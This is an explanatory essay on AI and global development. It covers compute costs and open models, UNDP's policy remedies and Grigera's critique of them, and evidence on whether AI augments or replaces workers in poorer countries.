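Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 18 of them. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each (Epoch AI, *Topic Overview*, 2026), so the total is several hundred thousand dollars before electricity and staff.

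Smaller models need less computing power, but they are weaker. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, found that the best model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the top model on another benchmark index, and the best for a single GPU scored 23 points below. The best open model trailed the best closed one by only three points. On these figures, a user with one GPU loses far more capability from limited hardware than from using open models instead of closed ones. Mozilla also surveyed developers about what makes open models hard to use, and 27 percent named the cost of computing, the most common answer. The results include no separate figures for Africa, where the share could well be higher.

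A free model is still useful to someone without a data centre. Several companies can host the same open model and compete on price, and a ministry can change hosts without changing models. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that, for many routine tasks, cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than the most advanced ones (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Some useful models are small enough to run on a phone. Farmers in East Africa use one to diagnose disease in cassava leaves without a signal.

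Open weights still leave users dependent on whoever trains the next version. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with full information about its training data, so outsiders could not rebuild any of them from scratch. Most popular open models are also Chinese, so a country that adopts them may replace American suppliers with Chinese ones. But nobody can withdraw an open model once users have downloaded it.

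### Four remedies

UNDP's first proposal, "driving innovation with intent", is for governments to use incentives to encourage AI that widens people's opportunities, and for researchers to develop benchmarks that measure what a system contributes to human development. Many current benchmarks compare machines with people. UNDP cites Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and argues that such tests encourage developers to build AI that competes with humans. Researchers anywhere could create a better benchmark cheaply, but it will change little unless developers want to score well on it. Public buyers could encourage this by requiring good results in their contracts.

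Shared infrastructure addresses the shortage of compute more directly. India plans a common computing facility for researchers and start-ups, and UNDP suggests that smaller countries pool access in a similar way. These countries cannot match the biggest spenders. The Stargate project in the United States has a planned budget of $500 billion, and the European Union responded with a €200 billion programme. Gambacorta and Shreeti also recommend public datasets and investment in open models. A consortium in Switzerland has shown that the public sector can do both, by training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing its weights, data and code. But Switzerland is among the world's richest countries, and a group of low-income states would probably do better to adapt an existing model.

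Competition policy suits some layers better than others. Cloud computing has rival providers, but switching between them is expensive, so Gambacorta and Shreeti want regulators to lower that cost. The same measure would have achieved little in chips, where there were few rivals to switch to. Regulators in poor countries have little leverage over these companies, which are based elsewhere, so poor countries have to hope that American or European authorities act. EU rules sometimes spread because companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere, and they may then protect people in Benin, who have no vote on them.

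International cooperation is supposed to give countries that don't build AI a say in how it is governed. The main instrument is the Global Digital Compact, a legally non-binding agreement that 193 countries reached at the UN in September 2024. It commits them to close digital divides, respect human rights online and govern AI in the public interest, and it provides for a continuing dialogue on regulation that includes countries without an AI industry.

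UNDP also cites an analysis of which of nine policy areas would benefit most from international coordination. The case was strong for evaluating models, monitoring incidents, managing risks, labelling AI content and overseeing companies that provide compute, but mixed for distributing chips. Countries may therefore find it easier to agree on making AI safe than on sharing the chips needed to build it.

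The compact's results so far fit this pattern. It has led to a UN scientific panel on AI. In July 2026, the panel warned that the rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality and proposed a shared framework for responsible development, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). This gives governments a common assessment to work from but does not supply them with computing power.

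### Grigera's objection: who is "we"?

Juan Grigera, who studies technology and development at King's College London, argues in *Development and Change* (2026) that the Human Development Report celebrates choice over AI but misidentifies who has it. King's Global Affairs (2026) summarises the argument in *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* Grigera welcomes UNDP's rejection of the idea that technology is beyond human control, but objects to the word "we" because it implies a shared decision in which a worker dismissed by an algorithm or a citizen under automated surveillance has no part.

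Grigera supports this by counting how often the report mentions AI. The term appears about ten times a page and is the grammatical subject of a sentence about twice a page, while the report mentions the firms that design and finance AI only in passing. He adds that the United States and China account for 88 percent of relevant foundation models, and that fewer than 20 corporations have produced almost every notable model since 2014. He fears that hopeful talk of choice will steer development money towards these same companies.

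The 2025 Human Development Report's chapter on power names Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google and gives their market shares. It also names ASML, the Dutch company that effectively controls the market for the most important chip-making equipment. The report describes the "outsized power that a few people, companies and countries have" and says that most people have little direct say over algorithms. The claim that the report hides the firms is therefore too strong, at least for this chapter.

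Grigera's point about grammar is more convincing. The 2025 Human Development Report argues that some AI models themselves exercise power over people, because they often act beyond their designers' effective control. Opaque systems do raise separate problems, but this wording makes it easier to overlook the company that chose to release one. The same chapter discusses market structure for about a page before turning to power more generally.

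His objection is strongest against UNDP's remedies. UNDP identifies who holds power but directs much of its advice at governments in general or at "we", without saying what Nvidia or the cloud companies should give up, or who could make them. The worry about development money is also reasonable. A public computing centre has to buy chips, and while one company dominates that market, much of the budget will go to it. A poor country can limit this dependence by choosing open models and contracts that let it change supplier, without waiting for the companies to agree.

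## Work: whether AI helps or replaces people

A country that does not build AI can still gain from it if AI helps its workers do more or better work. Economists call this augmentation, as opposed to automation, in which a machine takes over the task. UNDP's hopes for poorer countries depend on AI bringing more augmentation than automation.

### The hopeful argument

The 2025 Human Development Report develops the argument over several chapters. It has four steps:

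1. Earlier software automated routine tasks and narrowed the manufacturing route out of poverty.
2. AI is different because it makes advanced expertise widely available.
3. The least skilled workers gain the most from it.
4. Expertise is scarcest in poorer countries, so AI that augments workers can narrow the gap between countries.

UNDP describes several ways AI could help. A manufacturer that wants to adopt a technique from abroad often has nobody who knows how. A search engine only helps people who know what to look for, but a chatbot can take a vague question and suggest what to ask next. AI may also benefit industries beyond the one that pays for it. Bangladesh exports clothing successfully but has had little success moving into design or marketing, and UNDP thinks AI could make such moves easier. AI also sometimes gives farmers better advice than the advisers who traditionally visit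 them.

UNDP's most concrete example is a service, road freight in Brazil. About two-thirds of the country's million freight drivers work for themselves, so they have no employer to find them loads or plan their routes. Brazilian digital platforms now do this and handle more than half of the country's road freight. This suggests that software can make self-employed people more productive, but UNDP does not attribute the gain to AI.

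### What earlier software did

The history behind the argument is fairly well established. Conventional software follows instructions a programmer writes in advance, so it suits tasks with fixed steps, such as bookkeeping or assembly. As computing became cheaper, firms automated more of this work, and factory and office jobs in the middle of the pay scale declined.

Automation also affected poorer countries. It made their cheap labour less attractive and forced their exporters to buy more machinery to stay competitive, so factories could grow without hiring many people. The economist Dani Rodrik calls this "jobless industrialization".

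But software also created work. India alone employs more than five million software developers, and many countries hoped to follow it into services. VoxDev, a website on development economics, warns that AI may disrupt such growth models, and points to basic services that freelancers sell online, including copyediting, logo design and simple coding. UNDP presents AI as a way around the shortage of factory jobs, but AI could also close off services, the main alternative to factory work.

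### The call-centre study

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that weaker workers gain most from AI. It covers 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. About 89 percent of the agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, which makes the study unusually relevant to poorer countries.

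The AI tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past conversations and given extra weight to those of the best agents, so in effect it passed on their habits to the other agents.

The company could not train all its agents at once, so people in the same team got the tool in different months, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these differences to estimate its effect:

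problems solved per hour = agent effect + month effect + experience effect + β × AI + error

The agent effect accounts for some people always being faster than others, and the month effect accounts for busy seasons. AI equals 1 once an agent has the tool and 0 before, so β measures what the tool adds. The estimate was 0.30 extra problems an hour, a 15 percent rise from the earlier average of 1.97.

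Less skilled agents improved by 30 percent. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Some of the improvement lasted during outages of the tool, which suggests that agents had learned from it.

Managers chose who got the tool first, which could have biased the results, but a small randomised pilot gave similar ones. A bigger limitation is that the researchers had no data on wages or on how many people the company hired. UNDP also cautions that nobody knows whether the finding applies to more complex jobs or will last. The Kenyan business owners described earlier are one reason to doubt that it applies everywhere, since the weaker ones lost out.

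Higher productivity does not guarantee more jobs. If customers asked the same number of questions, a company whose agents solved 15 percent more per hour would need 13 percent fewer hours of work. It would need 15 percent more questions to keep all its agents busy. Conceição (2025), in *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development?*, asks whether demand for cheaper services would grow enough to create jobs, and answers only "perhaps". At KB Bank in South Korea, subcontracted call-centre workers lost their jobs as the bank used more chatbots, but a union campaign reversed the layoffs.

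### Fewer first jobs

Newer evidence from the United States suggests that AI may make it harder for beginners to get a job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

| Employment of workers aged 22–25 | Change, November 2022 to June 2026 |
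|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Three least exposed groups | +10% |

For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (1 − 89/110). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. It came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and older workers showed no comparable gap.

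The decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their own work. This supports UNDP's view that the way people use AI matters.

The researchers do not claim that AI caused the decline. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs also halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from about 18 percentage points to 9. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, so AI has not caused widespread job losses.

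The two studies are compatible because AI can help a new employee learn quickly while also reducing the number of new employees a firm needs. One possible explanation is that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a graduate has to offer, but complements knowledge from experience. If so, "the least skilled gain most" may be true only of people who already have a job. That would be a serious problem for low HDI countries, where populations are young.

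### Which jobs AI could affect in poorer countries

Using data from the International Labour Organization, UNDP estimated that about 10 percent of jobs in every HDI group are exposed to augmentation by AI. Conceição notes that low HDI countries have 20 such jobs for each one exposed to automation, while very high HDI countries have three. By these ratios, about 0.5 percent of jobs in low HDI countries and just over 3 percent in very high HDI countries are exposed to automation.

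However, the largest share of exposed jobs falls into neither category. UNDP calls these jobs "a big unknown" because AI could either augment or automate them. The favourable ratio of 20 to 1 excludes these jobs, and counting them could easily change it. The method also dates from 2023, when AI could do much less.

A job exposed to AI may not change, because using AI has to make financial sense. UNDP cites a study that found computer vision could automate tasks in 36 percent of US private-sector jobs but would be worth the cost in only 8 percent. Low wages may therefore protect some workers in poorer countries from automation.

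A lack of equipment can also prevent AI from helping workers. In Latin America, many workers whose jobs could benefit from AI do not use a computer at work. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) argues more broadly that AI's effect depends on what is holding a country back. Cheap expertise will help a workshop that lacks technical advice much more than one that lacks electricity or customers. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) adds that countries must adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions.

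In UNDP's survey, people in low and medium HDI countries were both more hopeful about their work and more worried about it than people in very high HDI countries:

| Expected effect of AI | Low and medium HDI | Very high HDI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity at work | 70% | 54% |
| Help finding new kinds of jobs | 64% | 52% |
| Current job "significantly changed or replaced" | 57% | 40% |

UNDP describes the 57 percent as people who expect AI to replace their jobs, but the question also covered significant changes to those jobs. All the figures are higher because they include half of the people who gave a neutral answer. UNDP also uses the question about new kinds of jobs to measure augmentation, although helping someone find another job is different from helping them do their current one. The answers show that people expect upheaval, but give little evidence about whether they will benefit.

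### Radiologists

UNDP's main example of augmentation is radiology. Despite a 2016 forecast that AI would make radiologists unnecessary within a decade, demand for them has grown and there is a worldwide shortage. UNDP says this is because reading scans is only part of the job, interpreting the AI's output creates new work, and faster reading leaves radiologists more time for their other work.

According to King's Global Affairs, Juan Grigera instead attributes the demand for radiologists to staff shortages and limits on how many can train. He adds that radiologists have some of the highest burnout rates in medicine, and that one study found more burnout among those who used AI.

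Grigera's explanation weakens the example. A shortage can persist whether AI creates work for radiologists or merely fails to replace them, so it is weak evidence that AI has made radiologists more valuable. The example is still good evidence against the 2016 forecast, because the shortage should have eased if AI had taken over most of their work.

Grigera also distinguishes between augmentation that gives workers more discretion and augmentation that gives them less. An architect who uses AI to test designs has more options. A council officer who used to write replies to residents may end up approving replies that AI wrote. Both produce more, but the officer's job has become worse.

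UNDP gives a similar example from car factories, where automated systems set the pace and record each worker's mistakes. The pressure can cause errors, and an error may force workers to repeat a whole process. UNDP recognises the problem, but its figures on augmentation do not separate good jobs from bad ones.

### Limits that AI has passed, and one that remains

Some of UNDP's reassurance depends on what AI could not do in early 2025. The 2025 Human Development Report lists counting words and reversing a list among the tasks that were difficult for language models, but the models it refers to are long out of date. It also argues that writing code is only one part of software development, and that the conversations, negotiations and user testing around it will "likely remain beyond the reach of AI".

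AI's abilities have been changing too fast for such lists to stay accurate. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen note that AI's scores on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 percent to 71.7 percent between 2023 and 2024. They also cite later research in which AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. A fixed set of tasks leaves out much of the negotiation that UNDP describes, but AI's limits in a given year are a weak basis for reassurance about jobs.

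Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Where AI does best alone, an employer has a reason to replace the worker.

UNDP also argues that someone has to take responsibility for decisions, however capable AI becomes. In *Envisioning the human development opportunity of AI*, Conceição writes that people, unlike AI, have "skin in the game". A judge who denies bail has to answer for the decision, and a defendant may reasonably want that accountability even if software predicts more accurately.

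Having people sign off on AI decisions may not protect many jobs, though. One doctor could sign off hundreds of AI diagnoses a day but would have little time to check any of them. UNDP itself warns that people can lose their sense of accountability as their part in the work shrinks. Society would have to decide how much human attention each decision deserves and pay people to give it.

### Wages and profits

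AI could reduce inequality among workers within a country. Earlier software raised the pay of doctors, lawyers and other experts relative to that of people with routine jobs. If AI lets more people do expert work, experts become less scarce and their pay advantage could shrink. UNDP thinks this is possible, and notes that the US labour market no longer seems to be splitting into high- and low-paid jobs.

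So far, there is little sign of this happening through pay. In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that firms were adjusting how many people they employed, while base pay changed little. Fewer jobs for young graduates would reduce the advantage of an education without helping people who have less education.

Even if pay became more equal, owners of companies, machines and property could take a larger share of total income. UNDP notes that this share has tended to rise with past digital advances. In the United States, workers' share of income was falling long before generative AI, so AI cannot be the main cause of that decline.

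UNDP adds that since the late 1980s, machines in some rich countries have taken over tasks faster than new tasks have appeared. AI could speed this up, although its role in any recent change is unproven. If owners' share of income kept rising, inequality might grow even as pay among workers became more equal.

### The "complementarity economy" and who can pay for it

UNDP's remedy is the complementarity economy, which favours AI that works with people. UNDP especially wants to avoid what Daron Acemoğlu calls so-so AI, which removes jobs while adding little productivity. For example, if a company replaces a clerk who costs $500 a month with software that costs $480, the clerk loses a job and the company saves only $20 a month.

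If a government taxes wages more heavily than machines, a company may save money by automating even when the machine is no better than the worker. UNDP therefore suggests rebalancing taxes on labour and capital. It prefers a broad tax on capital income to a "robot tax", which could hold back one particular technology. It also proposes public research into AI that helps workers, and subsidies for firms that adopt such AI.

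Social dialogue, meaning negotiation between employers, workers and sometimes governments, costs the state much less. UNDP's examples include:

- **Japan:** The retailer Aeon agreed to protect jobs, move workers into more valuable roles and raise pay for its part-time staff.
- **Brazil:** Banks agreed to pay for women to take information technology courses.
- **Germany:** Deutsche Telekom agreed to use automation to reduce subcontracting first, and to retrain its own employees.

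Deals like the German agreement can leave some workers out. That agreement protects permanent staff partly at the expense of subcontractors, and many call-centre agents in poorer countries are subcontractors. Self-employed people, such as most of Brazil's freight drivers, have no employer to negotiate with.

For people who lose work, UNDP recommends social protection and training. It acknowledges that retraining is difficult because new jobs often appear in different places and require different skills. Social protection and training are also the most expensive remedies, and many developing countries struggle to collect more than 15 percent of GDP in tax, a level that UNDP associates with better growth and development.

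Fifteen percent of income per person is about $570 a year in Benin and about $7,200 in Japan, adjusted for prices. In Benin, that $570 would have to pay for schools, clinics, roads and everything else before any AI subsidies.

Rebalancing taxes may also achieve less in a poor country. Where most people work for themselves or off the books, few employers pay taxes on wages, so cutting those taxes would do little to encourage hiring. Much of the profit from AI goes to companies based abroad, which makes it harder to tax. A government in this position could probably afford labour rules, support for collective bargaining and a few well-chosen training schemes, but it would need outside help to pay for the whole programme.
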